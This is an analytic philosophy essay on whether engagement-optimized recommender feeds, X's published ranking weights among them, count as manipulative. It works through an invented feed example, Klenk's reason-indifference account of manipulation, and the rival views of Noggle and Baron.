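# Are engagement-optimized recommender systems manipulative? The charge of indifference to users' reasons

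## How does a feed trained on engagement choose what to show, and what are a user's reasons?

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for a particular person from a stock too large to look through. Online shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films, and social media companies to fill the feed, the stream of posts a user sees on opening the app. Many large feeds rank posts by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time or purchases. The company trains a model on past behaviour to predict what each user will do next, and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. Companies do this for commercial reasons. Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that time on the platform, interactions and advertising clicks all correlate with profit.

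Philosophers have begun to ask whether this kind of influence is manipulation. The word usually suggests a schemer. The essay collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) opens with Shakespeare's Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will believe his wife unfaithful. A feed may have no schemer behind it, since nobody at the company need have wanted a given user to be angry on a given evening. Some accounts of manipulation therefore do not require a schemer. Michael Klenk, one of the collection's editors, holds that purposeful influence is manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. Others think that manipulation without a manipulator's intention is a contradiction, or nearly one. The dispute depends on how these feeds work and what philosophers mean by a reason.

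### From candidates to an order

Running a large model on every post in the archive each time someone opens the app would take too much computation, so a platform first uses a simpler search to gather candidates. These include recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. The model scores only these candidates, so a post the search leaves out never gets a score, however much the user would have valued it. X (formerly Twitter) was the first very large platform to publish code for this process in much detail. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the search in the 2023 version returned roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from followed accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the number for the 2025 version at about 1,700.

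The ranking model then scores each candidate post for the particular user. It first predicts how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, share it, block its author and so on, and often how many seconds the user will spend on it. The 2023 model drew on several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. The version that X released in January 2026 relies heavily on the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

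Forecasts alone do not give an order, because one post may have a good chance of a like and another a good chance of a reply. The platform therefore collapses them into a single number by a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao distinguish estimating the p's from setting the w's. Estimates of the p's are forecasts, which can be checked against what users later do. The w's are the platform's judgements about how much each reaction is worth, and no amount of data on users' behaviour can establish that a like should count for half a repost.

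An invented feed with only three terms makes the arithmetic visible:

Score = P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 0.02 × expected seconds

Suppose three posts reach the ranking stage. Post A is an outrage clip, Post B is an explainer on a subject the user is studying, and Post C is a neighbour's warning that the river may flood their street.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Expected seconds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
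| A, outrage clip | 0.10 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.10 + 1.00 + 0.80 = 1.90 |
| B, explainer | 0.15 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.85 |
| C, flood warning | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75 |

The feed shows A, then B, then C. The clip comes first even though it is the post the user is least likely to like, because its reply term alone is larger than the total score of either other post. In a weighted sum, any predicted action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. With the invented weights, a one-in-five chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a certain like or fifty seconds of viewing.

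Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of slower, more deliberate thought than a like, and they have some evidence for this. Among posts from the 2024 US election campaign that drew equal total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement for posts linking to credible sources and 33.0% for posts linking to low-credibility ones. These are averages, however, and a particular reply to an outrage clip may be a careful rebuttal or a one-word insult. A term for P(reply) counts both the same.

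Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that a safety classifier has flagged. Some of these filters run before the posts are ranked by score and some after. A final program then adds advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

The user's next action becomes training data. Say she scrolls past the clip without replying. The model had estimated a 0.20 chance of a reply, and training compares forecasts like that one with outcomes over a huge number of cases, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. (These parameters are separate from the weights in the score, which engineers choose.) Graff describes the loop more simply, as a positive signal when users stay longer, interact more or click more advertisements, and a negative signal when they do not. On both descriptions the system learns only from behaviour. The data are also skewed,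 since they include no responses to posts that the feed never displayed.

### The weights X has published

X first released this code in March 2023, updated it in 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 with a system built around Phoenix, a ranking model that uses technology from the Grok language model. The latest full release, on 13 August 2026, added a configuration file with working weights, which the earlier releases had mostly lacked, according to Antipov's (2026) article for a Russian security news site, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

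JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a personal blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the repository, describes the release in detail. A few thousand candidates go in, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, and the score is their weighted sum. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and each second of viewing 0.004. Some weights are negative; the one for reporting a post is −234. A personal blog is a weak source for these numbers, but other readers of the code agree on several of them. Li and Gao also give 5.0 for a reply, down from 13.5 in 2023. Business Insider, as relayed by Social Media Today, puts a copied link at about 20 and replies, quotes and private shares at about 5 each.

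The weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not a count of what other people have done. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong, as JOPR explains. Reports are also very rare, so their tiny predicted probability needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. For the same reason, the ratio of 40 between the weights for a copied link and a like does not mean that X values one forty times as much as the other.

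X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, says the released code is the ranking code the platform uses every day, and X says that outside researchers with early access trained and ran the Phoenix scorer themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Running the scorer shows that the code works, but not that X's servers use the same code with the same settings, and Bekavac and Mayer stress that outsiders cannot confirm this. Their audit of the 2025 version found 13 places where the live pipeline depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. That count does not carry over to August 2026, but their general caution still applies, because a value in a public file may be only a default that the company overrides in production.

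Published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted after the 2023 release that platforms adjust them often, and that X had already changed its published file once. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, online by October 2026, suggests that the August values may have changed too. It is safest to treat the August release as a description of the current design, a weighted sum of predicted actions, and to expect any particular number in it to be out of date soon.

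The particular weights matter less than the fact that somebody has to choose them, as the three posts show. If we keep the same forecasts but use X's August weights for likes, replies and seconds of viewing, leaving out its other terms, post A scores 1.21, post C 0.44 and post B 0.295, so the flood warning overtakes the explainer. The user and the posts are the same, but X gives viewing time much less weight, relative to replies, than the invented formula does.

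X then adjusts the sum. JOPR lists a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow, successive reductions for further posts by the same author, a chance for little-seen posts by small accounts, and a reshuffle for variety. There is also a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts when the author and the user follow each other. If the neighbour and the user follow each other and the bonus applies, the warning's score rises to 1.19. If the outrage clip comes from an account the user does not follow, its score drops to about 0.91, and the warning ranks first.

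That looks like the order most people would want, but it results from the bonus now added to the score when the user might reply to a neighbour. A warning from the same neighbour that didn't invite a reply would get almost no bonus.

### Reasons and ways of influencing people

Philosophers use "reason" in two main ways. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something, whether or not the person notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone actually acts on. Suppose a man leaves his umbrella at home because the sky is clear at breakfast, but heavy rain is on its way. The rain is a normative reason for him to take the umbrella, even though he doesn't know about it. The clear sky is his motivating reason for leaving it behind. If he had checked the forecast and taken the umbrella because of the rain, the rain would have been both his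 normative and his motivating reason. If he had mistaken last week's forecast for today's and carried an umbrella on a dry afternoon, he would have had a motivating reason but no normative one.

Much behaviour has a cause but no motivating reason in this sense. A driver who slows down to look at a crash on the other side of the road might be unable to say what spoke in favour of looking, or might say he wished he hadn't. A log of car speeds would still record that he slowed down. Similarly, a log of viewing time records forty seconds whether a feed's user was studying a post or staring at it, appalled.

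Reasons also help to distinguish three ways of getting someone to do something. Suppose the neighbour wants the user to move her car off the street before the river rises. He could persuade her by showing her the reading on the river gauge, which bears on the choice, and letting her weigh it for herself. He could coerce her by threatening to smash the windscreen if the car is still there at nine. Coercion attaches a penalty so bad that refusing is no longer an acceptable option. It need not cloud the victim's thinking, since giving in to a serious threat may be sensible. Or he could hint that everyone on the street already thinks she is selfish, knowing that she is anxious about what people think and will do almost anything to relieve that anxiety. Most people would call that manipulation, even though the river really is rising and moving the car is a good idea.

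Graff gives the usual rough definition of manipulation as an intentional attempt to make someone's decision-making depart from certain rational standards. Graff argues that this definition fits social media badly because it is hard to say whose intention it would be. Jongepier and Klenk list as open questions how manipulation differs from coercion and persuasion, whether it has to be hidden, and whether it is always wrong.

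Of the three, coercion fits a feed least well. The ranking involves no threat, and the user can close the app, even if she finds it hard. Persuasion is more complicated. Individual posts often argue and inform, as the explainer in post B mainly does, but ranking one post above another offers the user no reason to read it first.

In the example, her reasons are fairly plain. Water may reach her door tonight, so she has a strong normative reason to read the warning before anything else. She also has a reason to read the explainer, because she is trying to learn the subject. Whether she has a reason to watch the clip depends on what is in it, since some outrage is warranted and she might be better off knowing what caused it. The score has terms for likes, replies and seconds, but none for the flood, her studies or the clip's accuracy. X's formula is far longer, but according to JOPR its sixty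 or so terms are also predictions of what the viewer will do, from copying a link to reporting the author.

Her reasons may still affect the score indirectly. If people tend to like warnings that turn out to be useful, the warning's usefulness accounts for part of post C's 0.30, and how well engagement tracks what users want is an empirical matter. But reasons can affect the score only through predicted behaviour. If the warning were replaced with a false rumour of a flood for which the model predicts the same likes, replies and seconds of viewing, the score would still be 0.75 unless a filter caught the rumour. If the real flood were twice as dangerous but the predictions were unchanged, the warning would still rank third.

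This doesn't settle whether the absence of a term for users' reasons matters morally. A railway timetable also contains nothing about why people travel, and nobody calls it manipulative. But unlike a timetable, a feed trained on engagement is ordered by predicting what will hold people's attention.

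## Why do reason-indifference accounts call engagement-optimized feeds manipulative?

Many philosophers define manipulation by something the manipulator does to the target, such as tricking or pressuring him. Others define it by something the manipulator fails to do. Claudia Mills, Marcia Baron and Moti Gorin have defended versions of this idea. Michael Klenk has built a definition on their work, which he applied to newsfeeds from the start.

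### The definition

Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, a chapter from 2020, calls the manipulator M and the target S. M wants S to behave in some way, b, and uses some method, m, to bring that about. M aims to manipulate S only if:

(a) M aims to have S do b by means of m, and

(b) M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons S may have for doing b.

Condition (a) rules out accidental influence. If the neighbour's anxious face at the window makes the user wonder about the river, he has influenced her without trying to get her to do anything.

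Condition (b) concerns the method of influence, not the behaviour it is meant to produce. The neighbour who hints that the whole street thinks the user selfish may know that she ought to move her car, and may be acting for her sake. He still meets condition (b), because he picks the hint for its effect and doesn't care whether it shows her that the river is rising.

Klenk's examples of manipulation include an advertising manager whose clips make a detergent look stronger than its rivals without any evidence that it is, a school board that rearranges a cafeteria so that pupils will take the healthier food, and a mother who promises her small son Daniel chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. Klenk counts the last two as manipulation even though the pupils and Daniel probably have good reasons to do as the adults wish. Daniel's case shows that condition (b) must concern the reasons he already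 had, such as needing sleep, because the promise openly gives him a new reason to go to bed.

Klenk first called the attitude in condition (b) carelessness, by which he meant utter disregard rather than sloppiness. The manipulator makes no attempt to find a method that reveals reasons. Klenk compares this to being careless of one's reputation. Someone who never thinks about his reputation may still be widely admired, and a manipulator may likewise reveal good reasons by accident. The manipulator may also plan every detail, as Iago did, but he would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons.

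An engagement formula ranks posts without regard to whether they give users good reasons, so a false flood rumour would rank the same as a real warning with the same predicted engagement.

On these accounts, whether an act is manipulative depends on what the person attempts, so a failed scheme is still manipulative. A man who tells a friend to stop smoking because the experts agree that it causes cancer isn't manipulating her, even if she ignores him, since he means to give her a reason.

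The account resembles the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's analysis of bullshit, as Klenk acknowledges. Unlike a liar, who intends to communicate something false, Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk describes a similar indifference to reasons rather than truth, and extends the idea beyond speech. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a seller bakes cookies before a viewing so that the house will smell of them. A smell can't be true or false, but the seller has chosen it without considering whether it gives buyers a reason to buy the house.

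Klenk's account differs from Robert Noggle's influential one, which requires a bad intention. Noggle's manipulator intends to make the target violate some norm for belief, desire or emotion, for instance by believing something false. This makes manipulation resemble lying, whereas Klenk's 2022 chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* holds that it is more like bullshit. The difference matters for feeds because it would be hard to show that anyone at a platform intends users to hold false beliefs, and much easier to show that nobody chose the ranking formula to reveal users' reasons to them.

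### The argument about newsfeeds

The 2020 chapter applies the definition to "intelligent software agents", among them the software that curates Facebook's newsfeed. The argument is short:

1. If intelligent software agents attempt directed and careless influence on users, they manipulate those users.
2. Some intelligent software agents do attempt directed and careless influence on users.
3. So some intelligent software agents manipulate users.

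"Directed" stands for condition (a) and "careless" for condition (b). Klenk says that premise 1 follows from his definition. Strictly it doesn't, because "only if" states what manipulation requires, not what is enough for it. But in the same chapter he says he will call any agent who meets both conditions manipulative, and *(Online) Manipulation*, his follow-up paper, uses "if and only if", which closes the gap. The follow-up also lets the variable b be a thought or a feeling, which suits feeds because an evening of scrolling may leave someone angrier without making her do anything.

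Premise 2 requires a claim about what software aims at. Klenk bases his on a 2018 model by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, which treats software and user as players in a repeated game. The software makes a move, such as recommending a video. The user's response reveals something about her and also determines the software's payoff, which in some systems depends on the probability that she clicks. On this model, anyone who knows what the software maximizes knows what it intends, and Klenk accepts that his argument depends on the model. He answers the objection that software has no real intentions by saying that it at least shows intention-like states, such as aims, and that these are enough. His later papers replace this one-sentence reply.

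His main support for premise 2 is that the aim of maximizing engagement crowds out the aim of revealing reasons. He points out that nobody can intend both to leave a room and to stay in it. The conflict between engagement and reasons is less direct, since the same post can hold a user's attention and show her something that matters. But a feed can't maximize both unless the two always put posts in the same order. Suppose the invented feed also has a calm account of the events in the outrage clip. The clip scores 1.90 and the calm account 1.60, so the clip goes first. If the calm account had scored 2.00, it would have gone first because of that score, and its merits would have counted only through the predictions. Except in an exact tie, only the scores can decide the order.

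Klenk discusses a real case with this structure. Cronometer, a nutrition app, emails customers that most people who log at least one activity in their first week go on using the app. The email offers a reason, and the company may well intend it to. But if the company sends it only because it is the most reliable way to get people to log something, then on Klenk's view the company is choosing whatever makes the action most likely, and it is incidental that the email gives a reason. Christopher Burr suggested to him that software might reveal reasons to win users' trust. Klenk agrees that it might, but says this would still be manipulative, because revealing reasons would be a means and not a final end. This standard is demanding, since a doctor may explain a drug's side effects mainly so that the patient will keep taking it. Klenk later relaxed the standard.

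The crowding-out argument works for a system that only maximizes engagement. In real feeds, adjustments and filters like X's also affect what users see, but none of these is obviously there to reveal reasons. The argument also needs evidence that platforms maximize engagement. In 2020 Klenk admitted that very few researchers had studied the aims of the software or its designers, and he inferred the aim from the advertising business of companies such as Facebook and Google. The code that X has since published is more direct evidence, at least for one platform and as far as outsiders can trust the release.

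### Can software aim at reasons?

Klenk also supports premise 2 by arguing that software can't grasp reasons. A program may learn that users aged 25 to 30 are often interested in travelling and like new experiences, and predict that the prospect of a trip will excite them. But Klenk says it has only correlations between properties, and nobody can infer a person's reasons from those. Some philosophers hold that reasons don't depend on desires. Even those who base reasons on desires usually mean a person's considered desires, which her clicks may not show. Software that can't grasp reasons can't aim to reveal them, so Klenk sees grounds to suspect that its dealings with people are necessarily manipulative. In a follow-up, Klenk adds that most AI systems don't understand causes, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another.

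This is plausible for a recommender that works only from records of who clicked on what. A ranker that uses a language model to read the posts has more to go on. It could register that the neighbour's post is evidence of a flood, and that a flood matters to someone who lives on that street. Philosophers can dispute whether this amounts to grasping a reason or is just a richer set of correlations, but it is no longer safe to assume that software can't do it. (That X's ranking model borrows from Grok doesn't by itself show that it reads posts for their meaning.)

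The crowding-out argument still applies when the recommender reads the posts. Reading them may improve its engagement forecasts, but those forecasts still decide the order. A system that understands posts better might also be better at predicting which rumour will keep a user scrolling. But an engineer could instead instruct a language model to pick out posts that show the user something she has reason to know. The correlation argument would then no longer prove that the feed must be manipulative, and the charge of manipulation would depend on what a particular feed is for.

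Klenk had already lost confidence in the correlation argument, for a reason unrelated to language models. In a note to the 2022 chapter, he says he is no longer sure whether software's lack of agency would make it manipulative or remove it from the class of things that can be manipulative. A thermostat can't care about anyone's reasons either, and people don't criticise it for indifference. If this incapacity does exempt software, language models weaken the platforms' position, because a ranker that can recognise reasons, but that a company uses without regard to them, would be open to a charge that simpler rankers escaped.

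Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, says that we can understand generative AI systems as bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, but warns that his account might then make them necessarily manipulative. He sees this as a danger to the account because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

### From carelessness to function

The word "carelessness" also caused trouble because, as Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, it made people think of lazy manipulators, when the typical manipulator is a clever schemer. The 2022 chapter uses "negligence" instead, a word that the 2020 chapter had expressly ruled out and that lawyers use for failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, uses "indifference", which he dates to his 2022 work and still used in 2024.

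The follow-up paper responds to a rival view, defended by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, that manipulation is always hidden influence. Klenk describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes away from Twitter more resentful of the media and the Left. If manipulation had to be hidden, Marianne would have escaped it by noticing, and the obvious remedy for manipulative feeds would be to educate their users. On Klenk's view her awareness makes no difference, because manipulation depends on how the influencer chose the means. By the same reasoning, X doesn't make its feed any less manipulative by publishing its weights.

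Replacing intention was a larger change. In 2020, condition (b) described an attitude, since M had to disregard something. In 2024, Klenk defines manipulation as influence aimed at a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the chosen means. The explanation can cite a function, meaning what a thing is there to do, instead of anyone's intention. For example, some companies make subscriptions hard to cancel, and the function of that design is to lock customers in, whatever the individual designers intended. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, has said publicly that its makers knew they were exploiting a psychological vulnerability. Klenk thinks that even in this case, the connection between Parker's intention and the influence on any one user is tenuous.

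In Klenk's example, a website owner uses software that tests versions of a page on live visitors and automatically installs whichever sells most. The winner may be a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own interests. Because the owner only wanted sales, his influence is hard to class as manipulation on Noggle's account, but on Klenk's he may act manipulatively through indifference. A ranking model selects posts for each user in much the same way, using forecasts instead of live trials.

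Klenk's model case is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which suggests another video to the viewer. The system optimizes for a goal, so its influence is not accidental. But nothing requires it to reach that goal by revealing reasons. According to Klenk, the system does not check whether an extremist video gives the user any reason to watch it. If the suggestion's function is to produce another view, and does not include revealing reasons, the suggestion is manipulative even if everyone at YouTube means well.

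He cites no study of YouTube's system for this description, so the example illustrates the definition and isn't evidence about YouTube. Filtering out extremist videos wouldn't change the verdict, because predicted viewing would still explain how the remaining videos were ranked. Critics dispute whether a function is enough for manipulation when no person has the corresponding intention. A ranking model's function, at least, is fairly clear, since engineers train the model towards an explicit objective.

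Under this definition, even a feed full of excellent videos is manipulative if the system chose them for predicted viewing. A 2014 case from Gorin may make this easier to accept. A politician gives voters rational arguments, but she doesn't care whether they are true. She uses them because she thinks they are the best way to win the election. Klenk thinks this is still manipulation, and imagines a trickster who changes tactics when he learns that his voters are rational and fully informed. Presumably both would use smears if smears won more votes.

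Not everyone will share the intuition, since the voters did hear good arguments, and Klenk claims only "a lingering sense" that the trickster is acting manipulatively. But Gorin's politician is the closest human parallel to an engagement-trained feed at its best. The feed may show the user the explainer or the flood warning, but only while those posts score well.

Taken strictly, this standard would count nearly everyone who argues in order to get something as manipulative. Klenk therefore suggests, tentatively, that the motive to reveal reasons need not be the only or main one. It has to be one cause of the influencer's choice of means, and robust enough that the influencer would have chosen the same means in a range of other circumstances. A campaigner who wants to win, but would keep arguing honestly even if she lost some votes by it, passes this test, unlike Gorin's politician. A feed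 would pass if something in its design reliably favoured posts that show users their reasons, even when this reduced engagement somewhat.

Such a test is hard to apply. In the follow-up paper, Klenk applies one to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders, and asks whether the designers would have chosen the reminders if these had not revealed reasons for being mindful. He writes that the answer "no" would make the reminders manipulative. This must be a slip, because on his own account the manipulator is the one who would have chosen the method anyway. For AI systems, he proposes comparing what the system shows a user with what it would have shown her if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference. Making that comparison requires first saying what reasons she has and what it takes to reveal them, and he leaves both questions for further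 work.

### Manipulative without being wrong

Calling a feed manipulative in this sense doesn't by itself mean that anyone has done wrong. In the 2020 chapter, Klenk insists that manipulative software is not necessarily morally bad. He goes further in the follow-up paper, where he suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer young children, and accepts that very many ordinary sales will count as manipulative because the seller isn't trying to reveal the buyer's reasons. He has since said that keeping the category from growing too broad is a key challenge. He is a little sterner in the 2022 chapter, where he treats the failure to care about revealing reasons as a breach of a norm and so as an injustice, though sometimes a trivial one that other considerations outweigh, as in flirting.

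Klenk thinks manipulation is worse than non-manipulative influence, other things being equal. It gives people less opportunity to assess their own reasons, which weakens their autonomy and, on most theories of well-being, makes their lives go less well. He holds that choosing a manipulative method is some moral failing when a non-manipulative one would be just as efficient and safe.

That principle counts against the neighbour who hinted that the user was selfish, if showing her the river gauge reading would have worked as well. It counts less against a platform whose goal is engagement, because a feed that revealed reasons would rarely be as efficient. Anyone who thinks the platform does wrong therefore has to object to the goal itself, or show that what users lose matters more than that efficiency.

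## Is choosing content by its predicted effect enough for manipulation?

A feed doesn't threaten its users, and ranking one post above another isn't an argument, but these facts may not be enough to make the feed manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle asks whether every influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion has to be manipulation. Yawning seems to be a counterexample. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, point out that yawning is contagious and bypasses people's judgement, yet it makes no sense to say that someone who yawns involuntarily manipulates the people who yawn after him.

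Klenk's definition excludes the yawn because it covers only purposeful influence, but it is less clear whether it excludes enough. Klenk later changed "only if" to "if and only if", which makes the argument about newsfeeds valid, but rewording a definition can't show that everything that meets its conditions is manipulation. In the 2020 chapter, Klenk claims only that the account reveals "some crucial elements of manipulation". Those elements may not be sufficient. An intention to take something is a crucial element of theft, for example, but a guest collecting his own coat from a cloakroom has that intention too.

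A comedian who tries out jokes in small clubs and keeps the ones that get the loudest laughs is choosing them by their recorded effect, much as a ranking model picks posts. He tells each joke to make people laugh. If he never considers whether his audience has reason to laugh, he appears to meet both conditions, yet few people would call him a manipulator.

Klenk could accept that the comedian manipulates and add that it hardly matters. He thinks many everyday cases where someone could have used persuasion instead involve only "a slight blemish". Or he could say that the comedian does respond to reasons, because we have reason to laugh at a joke if it is funny, and loud laughter is good evidence that it is. The second reply is more convincing, but a platform could make it too.

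### Engagement under a constraint

Klenk's crowding-out argument treats maximizing engagement and revealing reasons as mutually exclusive aims. But two aims can be compatible when one limits how to pursue the other. For example, a delivery driver can try to finish her round as fast as the speed limit allows.

An engineer can build a ranker in the same way. Let E(x) be the total predicted engagement from showing a user the selection x, and let R(x) measure how well that selection shows her things she has reason to know. The ranker's task is then:

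maximize E(x) subject to R(x) ≥ r

Here r is the lowest value of R that the engineer will accept. Suppose the invented feed has room for two posts. The outrage clip scores 1.90, the explainer 0.85 and the flood warning 0.75, so without a constraint the feed shows the clip and the explainer, for a total of 2.75. The engineer then adds a rule that one of the two posts must be urgent for this user, and a separate classifier finds that only the flood warning qualifies. The feed now shows the clip and the warning, for a total of 2.65, which is the most engagement the rule allows.

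So a ranker can both maximize engagement and serve users' reasons, if it maximizes within limits. The crowding-out claim holds only for a ranker without such limits. But the rule explains only part of the feed. Asked why the warning appears, the engineer will cite the rule, which exists to show users what they urgently need to know, but she will explain the clip by its score of 1.90. On Klenk's view, whether something is manipulative depends on what explains the choice of means, so such a feed could be manipulative in showing the clip but not in showing the warning.

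The rule can matter even on an evening when it doesn't change the top two. If the warning had scored 0.95, it would have made the top two without the rule. But the rule would have kept it there if its score had fallen, and on Klenk's later, more relaxed test, it counts in an influencer's favour that he would have chosen the same means in other circumstances.

The engineer's reasons also matter. If she calculates R from clicks, the constraint is just another measure of engagement. Or the company may have adopted the rule only because people who miss a flood warning delete the app, and may intend to drop the rule as soon as it stops being profitable. In that case, revealing reasons is again a means to engagement.

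### True reasons as a means

Klenk counts such cases against the influencer. He likewise faults the nutrition app Cronometer for telling customers that most people who log an activity early keep using the app, if the company sends this message only because it works. It isn't obvious why that motive should count against the company, since the customer has received a true statement and perhaps a reason to act.

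The best answer is that she can't rely on getting a reason. The company might test the statistic against a warning that her "streak" is about to end, and send whichever gets more people to log something. The statistic might do better this month, giving her a reason, and the streak warning next month, making her slightly anxious about a number the company made up. The company follows the same policy both times, and Klenk finds fault with that policy.

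In the 2022 chapter, Klenk also separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. On his account, someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and the resulting belief need not be false. In his example, Desdemona really has been unfaithful, so Othello's belief is true, but Othello can still complain about how Iago led him to it.

This shows that influence can be manipulative even when its conclusion is true, but the case differs somewhat from the email. Iago's planted evidence would mislead Othello even if Desdemona were unfaithful. Cronometer's statistic, if accurate, is real evidence, though it may be weak, since keen customers probably log activities early and would have stayed anyway. Klenk's complaint is therefore plausible as a criticism of the company's attitude, but less plausible as an account of something bad that happened to the customer.

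### A user who asks to be amused

Now suppose the user comes home tired and opens the app because she wants to laugh. For Klenk, a present desire isn't enough by itself to give someone a reason, but her wish for amusement seems to have further support. Enjoyment is worth having, and on reflection she might well approve of spending twenty minutes on funny videos. She has a reason to watch them, and she seems to have made that reason clear by asking the feed for amusement.

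As with the comedian, choosing by predicted effect can be a way of choosing by someone's reasons when she has reason to want that effect. If she asks a friend for a joke, her request is why he picks the one he expects to make her laugh. If she had asked for advice about the river instead, he would not have told the joke.

The friend predicts what will amuse her, while an engagement formula predicts likes, replies and seconds of viewing. On the invented formula, the outrage clip still comes first because it draws replies and holds people for forty seconds. Her request doesn't affect the score, so she would see the same order if she had opened the app to find out about the flood, unless her recent activity had changed the forecasts. A feed with a "make me laugh" button would be much closer to the friend, provided that the button changed which outcome the ranking model predicted.

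One possible defence of the platform is that it is trading with the user. Klenk agrees with Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman that trading is less manipulative than nudging, and he argues that this is because anyone who trades has to represent the other party's reasons. Nys and Engelen consider Adam Smith's version of this defence, in which the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. Customers get what they want, and they can go elsewhere if they don't.

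Nys and Engelen reply that customers often don't arrive with fixed preferences, and that a well-designed shop can get them to buy more than they would have chosen. Similarly, a recommender can keep a user who came for twenty minutes on the app for longer than she would have chosen. Her request for things that amuse her doesn't cover whatever stops her from closing the app.

Klenk's view implies that even if she did agree to that as well, it would still be manipulation, though her consent would affect how much it matters. He mentions people who consent to manipulation in an experiment as a possible counterexample to his account of manipulated behaviour, and answers that the injustice can be trivial and the manipulation even welcome.

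### Alice, her feed and Brandon

Many philosophers think Klenk's conditions leave out what matters most, the manipulator's state of mind. Graff illustrates the disagreement with an invented case. One evening Alice opens a social network called Sharely and sees photos of her friends at parties and clubs. She has lately spent every free evening at home, and the photos make her dissatisfied with her life. Then an advertisement for a ticket seller appears. She follows the link, notices a concert by a band she vaguely likes, and buys two tickets after her friend Brandon agrees to come. Sharely's model had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

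In Graff's second version, Alice sees the photos but no advertisement. Brandon happens to message her at that moment and asks her to the concert. Alice may decide just as badly as before, but it would be odd to say that Brandon manipulated her, because he doesn't know what state she is in. So manipulation can't simply be influence that makes someone decide badly. Most people would judge the same message differently if Brandon had known about the photos and waited for an evening when she was feeling low.

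In 1996, Noggle argued that the difference lies in the influencer's intention to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of some ideal. Graff explains that the manipulator must himself accept the ideal, for example that emotions should fit the situation. Brandon has no such intention.

Noggle doesn't count it as manipulation when someone describes starving children in vivid detail to make him sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. Similarly, an editor who picked the outrage clip to make the user as angry as the events deserved wouldn't be manipulating her, but one who picked it to make her angrier than that would be. When a formula picked the clip and nobody had either purpose, Noggle's 1996 account gives no ground for calling the choice manipulative.

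Klenk (2021), in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, calls this the most influential account, though he rejects it. Noggle has since developed what he calls the Mistake Account (Noggle 2026, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*), which he defends in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. According to the publisher's description of the book, what all ordinary manipulation has in common is that it induces mistakes. Graff notes that these mistakes include akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement, as well as faulty beliefs and feelings. Including akrasia makes the account fit feeds well, because a user who stays for an hour after deciding on twenty minutes may have no false beliefs.

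The publisher describes how the influence works without mentioning anyone's intention. Before the book came out, Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, read Noggle as requiring manipulators to influence others intentionally. If that is still his view, Sharely's feed doesn't manipulate Alice unless somebody meant to influence her in that way. If inducing the mistake is enough, the feed may well manipulate her, but Noggle then needs another way to explain why Brandon doesn't, since his message may also have led her into a mistake.

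Marcia Baron regards manipulativeness as the character vice of steering other people too much, in the wrong way, or towards the wrong ends. The opposite vice, which she calls isolationism, is influencing them too little. Like Noggle, she thinks manipulation requires intent, though the intent may be subconscious.

Baron's requirement is easier to meet than his, however. In a passage that Nys and Engelen quote, she says that the manipulator's state of mind can combine the aim of getting someone to do what one wants with recklessness, meaning too little concern for the other person as an agent. On this view, someone has to want Alice to click and care too little about how that happens, but nobody has to want her to reason badly. The staff who trained Sharely's model on clicks may fit this description, if wanting users in general to click counts as wanting Alice to click.

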